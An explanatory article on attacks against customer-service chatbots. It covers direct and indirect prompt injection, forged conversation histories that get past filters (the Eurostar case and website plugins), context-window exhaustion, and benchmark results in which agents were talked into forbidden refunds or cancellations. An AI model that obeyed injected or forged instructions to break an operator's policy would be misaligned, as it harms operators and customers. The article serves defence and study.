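# Prompt injection, context-window exhaustion and guardrail bypass in customer-facing chatbots

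## How a company chatbot works and how it is attacked

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker writes something that makes the model disregard its developer's instructions. Company chatbots are easy targets because anyone with a browser can type into one. The company that deploys the chatbot (the operator) gives it rules, such as discussing only the company's products, promising no refund that the policy doesn't allow, and never showing one customer another customer's order. Members of the public can sometimes get a chatbot to break these rules. Sometimes a chatbot also stops following them reliably without any attack, because the conversation has become very long.

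### From question to reply

Suppose a customer of an online shop types that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's software includes that message in a much longer text, which it sends to the model. The text starts with the system prompt, the operator's instructions, which the software places ahead of the conversation every time it calls the model. The conversation history follows, containing everything the customer and the chatbot have written so far. The software also searches the shop's help pages and order records and adds any passages that look relevant, called retrieved documents. In this case, they are the returns policy and the record of the kettle order.

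Some operators first send the incoming message to a guard model, a separate and often small model that classifies it as allowed or not. If the message passes, the main language model reads the assembled text and writes either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a line of text in an agreed format that requests an action from other software, such as looking up a delivery date or paying out a refund. The shop's software carries out the request with whatever permissions the operator has granted and adds the result to the text for the model to read. After one or more such rounds, the model writes its answer, which a second check may classify before the customer sees it.

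"Guardrail" is a loose term for anything that keeps the chatbot within policy, whether a sentence in the system prompt or a separate program. Many chatbots lack some of these parts, and the simplest have only a system prompt and a model.

Now the customer adds that the kettle was a gift. The model has kept nothing from the previous turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full conversation every time. The developer can include earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model has no record of its own to compare them with. OpenAI likewise describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the history for the developer (Anthropic's feature is still in beta, and the stored history expires five minutes after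 the last request), which reduces how much the developer has to send, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input on every turn.

Model use is billed by the token, which is usually a word or part of a word. The context window is the most tokens a model can handle in one request. OpenAI counts the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning towards that limit, which was 128,000 tokens for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

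A conversation can fill this space quickly. Suppose the system prompt takes 1,000 tokens and each question and answer together add 400. When the customer asks a fiftieth question, the software also sends 19,600 tokens of earlier conversation, and the operator's rules make up only about 5% of the text. Over those fifty turns, the model reads about 540,000 tokens, although the operator, customer and chatbot have written only about 21,000.

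All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The software labels the parts, and OpenAI specifies that instructions under the "system" or "developer" label take precedence over the user's. But the model has only learned to follow these labels. Nothing enforces them, and current models don't reliably keep instructions separate from data. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) attribute both the usefulness and the weakness of these systems to a design in which any text in the context window can in principle affect what the model does next.

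### Direct and indirect injection

The survey introduces a taxonomy called PIAtlas, and its notation is a handy way to keep the attacks apart. The context that the model reads is a triple,

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments: retrieved documents, web pages, the results of tool calls, stored memories. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d purely as material. An attacker writes a text x and gets it into the context. If x sits in the user's message u, the attack is a direct prompt injection. If x sits in one of the data segments in d, it is an indirect one, which some authors call latent injection.

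In the kettle example, a customer carries out a direct injection by typing a message that gets the chatbot to give an unauthorised refund. An indirect injection would be possible if the shop's software also retrieved product reviews. A stranger could post a review containing instructions, and weeks later the software could copy it into the context of a customer's conversation. That customer has done nothing unusual and may well be the victim.

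Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's aim as a maximisation problem:

sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = True ], with R ∼ LLM(T(C, x))

Here V is the model's vocabulary of tokens, k is the length of the attacker's text, T(C, x) is the context with x embedded in it, and R is the model's response. JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of policy. The formula uses a probability because models generate text with some randomness, so the same words may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system break its policy.

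An operator can't simply list the malicious texts and block them, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of fifty tokens. Most attempts do fail. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from public datasets, and among the submissions to two attack competitions, only about 2% achieved their objective. But a low success rate is a weak guarantee for a public chat window, where an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. The actual figure for a shop's chatbot may differ, because real attempts aren't independent and the 2% comes from competition targets.

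Model vendors publish an order of authority for the parts of the context. Damianakis and Psounis condense several vendors' documents into one ranking, which is not an industry standard. It puts the model maker's hard rules first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the operator's instructions and then the user's message. Retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and text that a user quotes have no authority. Under this ranking, prompt injection occurs when text from a lower level overrides an instruction from a higher one.

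The indirect kind got its name in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) published *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that everyone had until then assumed the attacker was the user. Using Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open, they demonstrated that instructions on the page took effect even when they were invisible to the user. They also described attackers who email the instructions to an assistant that reads the inbox, or plant them in a snippet that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. The pasted snippet is hard to classify in the PIAtlas scheme. It arrives in u, which makes it direct by placement, but a third party wrote it and the user doesn't know what it contains.

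### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the older term, prompt injection, on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which a line of user text diverted OpenAI's GPT-3 model from a translation task. Willison, a software developer, had in mind SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Within days the new attack had its first public target, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users promptly got it to post its own instructions. SQL injection has a reliable fix, but on 16 September Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted that he knew of none for prompt injection.

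"Jailbreaking" came into use a few months later, when users of the newly released ChatGPT found they could get around its content filters, typically by setting up a fictional scenario in which the restrictions didn't apply. People soon mixed up the term with "prompt injection", and Willison (2024) complained about the confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* keeps the distinction. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection attacks an application and works only because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

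Damianakis and Psounis make nearly the same distinction. They define a jailbreak as an attempt to get content that the model's maker trained it to refuse, and an injection as an attack that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the operator's rules. Getting forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, since there are no instructions to override. The categories overlap. A customer who gets dangerous instructions from the kettle shop's chatbot has probably done both.

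Other authors don't keep to this. Greshake and colleagues count getting around content restrictions among the uses of prompt injection. So does OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. SC Media reports that OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaking in 2023 and had broadened the definition by 2025 to any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, including requests to ignore safety guardrails. Readers comparing statistics from different sources should check which definition each one uses.

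The narrower usage is more useful to an operator because it shows who has to fix the problem. A model maker can train a model to refuse help with weapons, which benefits all its customers, but it doesn't know the kettle shop's refund policy. The shop has to state that policy in text and find a way to make the chatbot follow it.

Bypassing a guardrail that is just a sentence in the system prompt is prompt injection. If the guardrail is separate software, the attacker must also get past it, either with wording that the guard model classifies as harmless or by a route that the software doesn't check. Greshake and colleagues noticed such a route in 2023, when some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text. A bypass is often only the first step, followed by the injection.

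### When the context fills up

Context-window exhaustion occurs when the context grows until the operator's rules lose influence or drop out. The term covers three failures that need different fixes.

In the mildest case, the operator's rules remain in the context word for word, but the model follows them less closely as the conversation lengthens. Researchers call this instruction drift. One response is policy re-injection, which adds the rules to the context again partway through the conversation. Some model interfaces now support this. Anthropic lets developers using its recent models add a system message mid-conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt at the start.

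The rules can also be lost when a conversation outgrows the context window and the operator's software or the model provider has to cut part of it. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced in the forum thread *Conversations API*, an oversized request fails by default. If the developer switches on automatic truncation, the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. An operator who has put rules among those items could lose them without any error message. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to select the relevant part of the history for each call, which carries the same risk if their selection code leaves out the rules. A rule that the operator added at the twelfth turn is also part of the history, and careless trimming will remove it. Compaction, the alternative to cutting, replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary,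 which can also leave out a rule.

The remaining failure is that some text can reach the main model unchecked. This happens if the chatbot accepts messages too long for the guard model's own context window, or if the software passes only part of each message to the guard model. The system prompt may still be intact in this case, and repeating it would not fix the check.

An attacker can cause any of these deliberately by padding a message or prolonging a chat. The first two can also happen to an honest customer with a complicated problem.

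### Running up the bill

Long inputs also cost money. OWASP's *LLM04*, the 2023 entry on "Model Denial of Service", describes attackers who consume so much computing power that the service slows down or becomes expensive to run. Its examples include streams of input that exceed the context window. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* replaced that entry in the next edition. It added "denial of wallet", in which the attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up the operator's costs, and copying a model through mass queries.

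An attacker can run up the bill by flooding a chatbot with enormous messages, even if the chatbot follows its policy in every answer. A chatbot can also lose track of its refund policy in a conversation that costs only a few pence. Rate limits and spending caps limit the bill but do little about the lost rules. A limit on the length of each input is the one control that helps with both problems.

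OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of the list to 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order. Prompt injection is first, as in every edition. Excessive agency, where a chatbot or agent has tools, permissions or freedom to act beyond what its job needs, is third. Unbounded consumption is sixth, up from tenth. Hidden context exposure, the leaking of system prompts and other background instructions, is eighth. Improper output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it, is tenth.

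Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list more because of expert opinion than recorded incidents. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the list, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. It gave that evidence a quarter of the weight in the ranking and a vote of practitioners the other three quarters. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that companies fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections were rare, or if companies didn't report incidents such as a chatbot giving away a discount.

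The table sorts the attacks by what the attacker controls and which component fails.

| Attack class | What the attacker controls | Which component fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's message (u) | The model, which ranks the user's text above the system prompt |
| Indirect injection | A data segment (in d), such as a review or web page | The model, which treats data as instructions |
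| Jailbreak | Usually the user's message | The model maker's safety training |
| Guardrail bypass | The wording of an input, or its route into the system | The guard model or other separate check |
| Exhaustion: rules weaken | The length of the conversation | The model's adherence to rules still in the context |
| Exhaustion: rules removed | The length of the conversation | The software that trims or summarises the history |
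| Exhaustion: checks miss text | The length of a single input | The guard model, or the software that feeds it |
| Unbounded consumption | The number and size of requests | The operator's limits on use and spending |

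## Direct prompt injection: customer-service bots talked into breaking policy

### The one-dollar Chevrolet and the swearing parcel bot

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at electric cars on the website of a dealership, Chevrolet of Watsonville, when he saw a chat window "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general it was, he asked it to write a computer program, and it did. He posted screenshots on Mastodon. Hours later someone copied them to X, and other people went to the site to try their own requests, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023).

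One of them, Chris Bakke, got the bot to accept one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price starting at $58,195. He used the simplest kind of direct injection. According to VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1*, he first gave the bot a rule about how to word every reply, then made the offer.

The agreement wasn't legally binding, and none of the reports mentions a sale. Fullpath, the software company behind the bot, took it off the Watsonville site, and other affected dealers began disabling theirs. A few days later Fullpath's chief executive defended the product in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023). He counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and reported that 99% of them failed. By that count, about thirty succeeded in one weekend, and a screenshot of any one of them could have gone viral.

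Fullpath had an obvious interest in these figures, and it also gave a different version. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, the company described more than 3,000 attempts to "hack" the bot and claimed to have stopped every one. Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused and kept to the subject of cars. Fullpath also released an update that identified users who made such attempts and banned them automatically.

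A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, was trying to find a parcel through the chatbot of the delivery firm DPD. It couldn't put him through to a person, so he asked it for other things. It told a joke, wrote a poem about its own uselessness, swore at him and, when he asked it to exaggerate, called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the chat. It seemed to be back online by the following Monday, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*.

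This may not have been an injection. Before it swore, the bot said it wasn't allowed to, which suggests that the rule was in its context and that Beauchamp's request overrode it. But a model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. If DPD's update had accidentally removed the relevant rules, Beauchamp had nothing to override, and the bot simply did as he asked.

As far as the reports show, both bots only wrote text. The reports are also weak evidence of how often a customer seeking financial gain would succeed, since the people involved were mostly experimenting for fun.

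### First replies to profit-seeking customers

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested direct prompt injection in December 2025 with 100 scripted messages from customers who want something they aren't entitled to, such as a waived fee, a discount or another person's records. The messages cover ten kinds of business, including an airline, a bank, a hotel and a healthcare portal. Zhang gave five models a system prompt for each business, sent them the messages and kept only the first reply. The models had no tools or retrieved documents, so they could promise a refund but not issue one.

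Zhang used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as judges. Both were also among the five models under test, so two other models would have been a cleaner choice. Each judge scored every reply from 0 to 5. An outright refusal scores 0, and a refusal with a useful alternative scores 3. A reply that agrees to the request but admits to lacking the access or authority scores 4, and one that agrees and appears to carry it out scores 5. Zhang counted 4 and 5 as successful attacks. The chatbot's agreement to sell a Tahoe for one dollar would have scored at least 4, even though nobody received the car.

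After adjustment for business type and judge, the attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 did clearly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o (the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap), so an operator can't assume that upgrading the model will fix the problem.

Zhang sorted the messages into five families of technique:

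| Family | What the message does | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Breaks a request into harmless-looking parts for the model to combine | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds text after the request to pressure or distract the model | 19.3% |
| Role play | Assigns the model a new role or claims authority for the customer | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request in an encoding or odd formatting | 12.3% |
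| Instruction manipulation | Tells the model to drop its earlier instructions | 10.2% |

The crude approach of telling the model to forget its rules came last. Both judges produced the same order.

The success rate of attacks depended more on the type of business than on either the model or the technique. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline bot and about 28% against the hotel bot. The rate was 13–17% for the bank, the car dealer and an electronics shop's hotline, and only 2–6% for the housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace bots.

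Each business had only about ten messages, and the messages asked for different things, so we can't conclude that airlines are inherently the easiest target. The healthcare messages mostly sought patients' records, which a model may refuse to hand over because of its general safety training, whatever the system prompt contains. The airline examples include fare waivers and refunds, which real airlines sometimes grant.

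The airline bot's system prompt told it to follow "all airline policies" and to offer goodwill only within caps, but it contained neither the policies nor the caps, so the model had to guess what Delta, the airline named in the prompt, allows. The judges scored how far a reply complied with the customer's request, not whether it broke a stated rule. Some of that 56% may therefore come from missing policy text, and an operator who writes out its fare rules could do better.

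### Customers who keep arguing

Customers can try again after a refusal, and support bots can often take actions as well as reply. To test both, researchers have built heavily on tau-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates airline and retail support desks. One language model plays the customer, and another plays the agent, which has a written policy and software tools for looking up and changing database records. The score depends on whether the agent makes the right tool calls. A successor, tau²-bench, adds a telecoms desk where, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the customer has to perform some of the steps.

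The simulated customers in tau-bench may ask for things they can't have, but they don't try to manipulate the agent. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) replaced them with an attacker called CRAFT. They first built test cases in which the attack succeeds if the agent takes a forbidden action. For the airline, they ran an agent with no policy on all 50 original tasks, compared its actions with the permitted ones, and inspected the differences by hand. This gave 20 cases, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. For the retailer, they created another 30 cases by adding a rule that the agent must verify a secret token before it touches a customer's account, and a tool that always reports that the check failed.

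CRAFT divides the attack among four language models. One identifies the parts of the policy that block the request, another generates a false premise under which the request would be allowed, and a third lists the facts the customer should conceal. The fourth conducts the conversation, for up to 30 turns. Removing the model that generates the false premise cut success against GPT-4o on the airline tasks from 70.0% to 46.6%, while removing the advice on what to conceal made almost no difference.

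The full CRAFT attack succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary tau-bench customer. Even the lower rate is alarming, because that customer uses no deliberate trickery. A well-known jailbreak text did worse than the ordinary customer, at 35.0%. CRAFT succeeded 80.0% of the time against Qwen2.5 70B, the weakest of the five agents.

Nakash and colleagues ran each case four times and also estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

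pass@k = 1 − C(4 − c, k) / C(4, k)

Here c is the number of successes in the four runs and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A case with one success out of four scores 25% for one attempt, 50% for two and 100% for four. By this measure, GPT-4o's failure rate on the airline tasks rose from 70.0% to 85.0% over four attempts.

In the retail tests, by contrast, GPT-4o skipped the token check in only 2.5% of attempts and in 6.7% of cases within four attempts. This is probably because the token rule depends on a tool that returns a plain answer, whereas many of the airline rules depend on facts that the customer can assert and the agent may not look up. But a clear rule wasn't enough for Qwen2.5 70B, which broke the token rule in 46.7% of cases within four attempts.

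Nakash and colleagues then tried three simple defences. The first repeated the full policy in the context before each step the agent took. The second repeated only the passages relevant to the customer's request. The third added a statement to the prompt that the policy outranks the user. The table gives CRAFT's success rates on the airline tasks, averaged over all five agents.

| Defence | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, four attempts | Average, one attempt | Average, four attempts |
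|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 85.0% | 67.5% | 85.0% |
| Ranking policy above the user | 57.5% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Repeating the full policy | 52.5% | 75.0% | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| Repeating relevant passages | 36.2% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% |

Repeating the relevant passages nearly halved the attack success rate against GPT-4o on a single attempt. On average, though, most of the benefit disappears if the customer can start over three times. Both kinds of repetition made DeepSeek-V3 more vulnerable. The best result also depended on the researchers selecting the relevant passages in advance for each test case. A live chatbot wouldn't have that help, and the operator's software would have to work out the request from a conversation with someone who is hiding part of it.

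The test favoured the attacker by letting CRAFT read the agent's entire policy, which is realistic for an airline's published fare rules but not for internal limits on goodwill payments. However, CRAFT didn't learn from its failed attempts, as a determined person would. The test also had only 20 airline cases, so a few easy ones could change the percentages considerably.

### Custom rules, one turn or several

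Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested a much wider range of rules, without tools, in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*. They had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for chatbots in 30 industries and extracted 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. For example, an online learning company might forbid its assistant from editing students' essays. These are operator rules in the narrow sense of the previous section. A standard content filter classed nearly all the forbidden requests as harmless.

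When the system prompt included the policy, the six models broke it in 0.2–3.9% of replies to a single forbidden request. Including the policy cut GPT-4o's rate from 9.6% to 0.2%. The rates with the policy included are well below most of Zhang's, probably because the policies were spelled out and the requests contained no tricks.

The researchers then placed two to four permitted questions before the forbidden one. This left the failure rate unchanged or slightly lower for five of the six models, and only the small Llama 3.1 8B got noticeably worse, at 7.9%. They also tested an adaptive attacker, which plans a route from innocent questions to the forbidden behaviour and adjusts it after each reply. The share of rules broken rose to 25.1% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for Qwen3-8B, with the other models in between.

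The comparison overstates the jump because the adaptive test counted a rule as broken if any of five strategies worked, and each strategy had up to seven turns. But even if only one strategy had worked for each rule that GPT-4o broke, the model would have failed in about 5% of conversations, 25 times its single-turn rate. Instruction drift probably doesn't explain the increase, since most violations came by the fourth turn.

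Role play was the most common strategy and among the most effective against GPT-4o, although it did only moderately well in Zhang's first-reply test, possibly because a fictional scenario needs a few turns to work. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the judge, again GPT-4.1, agreed only moderately with two human annotators on a sample of 26 difficult replies. In some of the supposed violations, the model had given only generic or fictional information.

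### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these three studies are out of date, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released successors to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The closest test of more recent models is *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), which pits a persistent customer against a retail agent with 33 tools. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which now have successors too.

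This customer can't see the policy and has to discover its limits by talking to the agent. It has a cover story and a series of persuasion tactics, such as urgency or claims of authority, and switches tactics as the agent resists. In one scenario, it tries to get a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the approval the policy requires.

The agents failed in 28.2% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8, 33.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 36.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.5% with DeepSeek v3.2. An agent also fails if it resists the attack but doesn't complete the legitimate request that the customer makes at the end, perhaps because it still treats the customer as a fraudster, so these aren't pure attack success rates. The figures can't be compared with CRAFT's to measure progress, because the tasks and the attackers' knowledge differ, but they show that the problem persists in much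 stronger models. When the same simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in only 11.8% of cases.

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, also found that live conversation makes agents less secure. Across 14 models, attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time when the agent worked alone and 41.1% when it also dealt with a simulated user. However, only one of the eight settings involves a customer faking an identity at a support desk, and in many of the others the attack arrives through documents or tools.

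The most troubling result for operators is that attacks succeed more often when the customer begins with an honest request. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had the customer first complete an unrelated, legitimate task, such as naming someone to collect an order, and then start the attack in the same conversation. The agents' mean failure rate across six models rose by 17 percentage points, to 56.3%. The researchers attribute this to trust built up during the first task. The length of the conversation alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because two of the models failed in 57.2% of cases with the legitimate task, but in only 39.9% when the attack was spread over a similar number of turns without it. However, the legitimate task also fills the context with successful tool calls, and the agent may just be continuing that pattern.

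Sending the full policy again just before the attack didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash together failed in 50.4% of cases without the reminder and 51.3% with it. Nakash and colleagues did get gains from reminders, but they repeated the policy before every step and used older models, so the results don't flatly conflict. The lack of improvement here suggests that the newer agents failed less because they had lost track of the rule than because they accepted a reason why it didn't apply. Software that checked each proposed change against the policy before the change took effect did somewhat better, though the two versions tested cut the failure rate on the basic attacks by only 8 to 9 points.

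## Guardrail bypass: the Eurostar chatbot

In 2025 Ross Donald, a security tester, found that he could get around the filter on Eurostar's chatbot because most of what he sent never went through it. The customers in the previous cases had to persuade the model itself. Donald works for Pen Test Partners, a British firm that companies hire to attack their own systems. He tried the chatbot on Eurostar's website while planning a train trip from London, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar, which runs passenger trains through the Channel Tunnel, hadn't hired him, but he tested under its public programme for reporting security flaws. Pen Test Partners published his findings on 22 December 2025.

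### One message checked, the rest trusted

Eurostar's chatbot had more protection than a system prompt. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that a filter screened each new message before the model read it, and that a message that passed could receive a cryptographic signature. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the server can later tell whether anyone has altered the message.

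The customer's browser stored the conversation and sent the whole history to Eurostar's server with every question, but the server verified the signature on only the latest message. Users can change what their browsers send, so Donald could put something harmless in the latest message and rewrite the earlier ones. The model then read the rewritten messages even though no check had approved them.

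Once past the filter, Donald used prompt injection to make the model reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

The system prompt told the model to write in HTML, the code used for web pages, so that it could link to help articles. Donald also found that the chat window rendered this HTML without cleaning it, so a manipulated reply could include a fake link or a script for the browser to run. Running a script in a page that somebody else is viewing is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) pointed out that the only viewer here was Donald himself, which makes it "self-XSS".

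The last finding was that the server accepted any text as a conversation or message identifier, although these were normally long random strings. Donald suspected that an attacker could combine this fault with the HTML fault to make a script replay in another customer's chat. He didn't test this, and it would work only if Eurostar's server stored chats and replayed them by identifier. The attacker would probably also have to learn or guess the victim's random identifier.

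Donald obtained no other customer's data. Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems, and that all customer data was protected by a login (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*).

### Six months from report to publication

Pen Test Partners first emailed Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but got no answer to either message. After nearly a month, a colleague of Donald's used LinkedIn to contact Eurostar's head of security, who told the firm to use the reporting programme it had already used. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and could find no record of the report. During this exchange, the head of security suggested that the firm's persistence might look like blackmail. Donald wrote in his published account that blackmail requires a threat and he had made none.

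Eurostar later admitted that it had overlooked the first email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). The company told City AM that it had addressed any issues "promptly".

It isn't clear how much Eurostar fixed. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had "even fully fixed every issue". SiliconANGLE reports only that the company dealt with some of the issues.

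### The same fault in website plugins

Eurostar's mistake is common. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made products that let a small business add a chatbot to its website without building one. Eight of them accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without verifying it. The researchers found those eight on about 8,000 websites, three-quarters of their sample. (An earlier poster from the same project, *Wild Chatbots* by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, gave 8 of 20 plugins and over 1,500 sites, based on a smaller scan of the web.)

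The 8,000 figure somewhat overstates the exposure. Two plugins account for over 80% of that number, and only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers visited from the whole sample had a working chatbot.

Seven of the eight plugins also let visitors add messages under the "system" label. Training a model to prioritize system messages over user messages does not protect against visitors who can apply that label themselves.

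On 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, a plain request for the system prompt succeeded 1% of the time. The success rate was 56% when the conversation history included a forged system message and 55% when it included a forged chatbot reply. This comparison exaggerates the effect of forging because the forged messages also contained a manipulative instruction.

Kaya and colleagues separated the two in a laboratory test. They built a simulated sales chatbot for a water-bottle company and tried to make it write a computer program, the same off-topic task that Chris White got the Chevrolet dealer's bot to do. They placed the same manipulative instruction in different parts of the conversation history, using eleven models and trying each combination ten times. Only the five OpenAI models accepted extra system messages.

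| Operator's system prompt | Typed as the user | Forged as a chatbot reply | Forged as a system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a role but few limits | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Forbids tasks outside the role | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Also forbids coding by name | 0% | 15% | 24% |

Both stricter prompts stopped the typed attack completely, but neither stopped the forged ones. An operator who tested a chatbot only by typing into it would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

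The models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently. Anthropic's recent models now accept system messages partway through a conversation, so a plugin that passes on forged system messages could also expose those models to the attack in the last column.

Kaya and colleagues warned all eight plugin makers in October 2024. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' workflows depend on being able to modify messages, and it added only a logged warning. The other six hadn't fixed the fault when the paper came out. The researchers counted about 5,700 sites using the seven unfixed plugins in April 2025.

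### Was it a vulnerability?

Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool that tests language-model applications by attacking them, thinks Pen Test Partners oversold its findings. In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, he argues that a vulnerability requires both a crossed security boundary and a demonstrated impact from crossing it, such as stolen data or an unauthorised action.

By that standard, D'Angelo finds only one clear security bug, the unsafe HTML, which he rates as low severity. HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, lists self-XSS as ineligible unless it affects other accounts. D'Angelo accepts that the server trusted the browser too much, but he questions what an attacker gains by getting past the filter of a public help bot that has no tools and no private data. The attacker can steer the model with different text, which he considers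 normal for a language model. He would have changed his mind if Donald had read another customer's chat, altered a booking, or run a script in the browser of another customer or a support agent.

Donald doesn't dispute much of this. He wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious", and he was concerned about what would happen once Eurostar connected the same design to bookings, personal data or accounts. So the two mostly disagree about whether a fault should count before it can hurt anyone.

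D'Angelo's severity rating seems right for the chatbot that Donald tested, but he overlooks a harm that doesn't depend on access to private data. Someone who can steer the bot freely can use it as a general-purpose model at the operator's expense. Operators seem to care about this, since 97% of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live sites included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's scope. The developers of the most popular plugin later added an explicit ban on coding to its default prompts, which the researchers think was a response to real abuse.

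Donald's worry about future features was also realistic. When the plugin study began in mid-2024, most of these chatbots could only write text. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them. Of these, 42 had tools that the site's own developers had defined, and leaked descriptions suggested that these tools could look up orders or recover passwords. A developer who adds such a tool may well assume that the existing filter works.

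Companies do treat such flaws as serious when the chatbot can act or when the damage reaches another person. The researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards for flaws in customer-service chatbots, some of which could send email from the company's own address, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*

In October 2026 another security firm, Parameter, demonstrated on ChatGPT, by a different route, the kind of attack Donald had only suggested. HTML in a shared chat could run code in the account of a signed-in user who opened the link, and the code could read that person's private conversations. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the flaw its highest severity rating and fixed it within eight days. ChatGPT isolated the HTML from the rest of the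 page, so Parameter needed another flaw to escape that isolation. Eurostar's chat window inserted the HTML directly, so its customers were protected mainly by the lack of any known way to show one customer's chat to another.

### Whether system prompts need to be secret

The two sides also disagree about the leaked system prompt. Pen Test Partners counted the leak as information disclosure because the prompt shows how the chatbot decides what to say and could help someone plan a later attack. D'Angelo replies that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer Claude apps and xAI publishes those of its Grok models, and that seeing Eurostar's prompt didn't let anyone do anything new.

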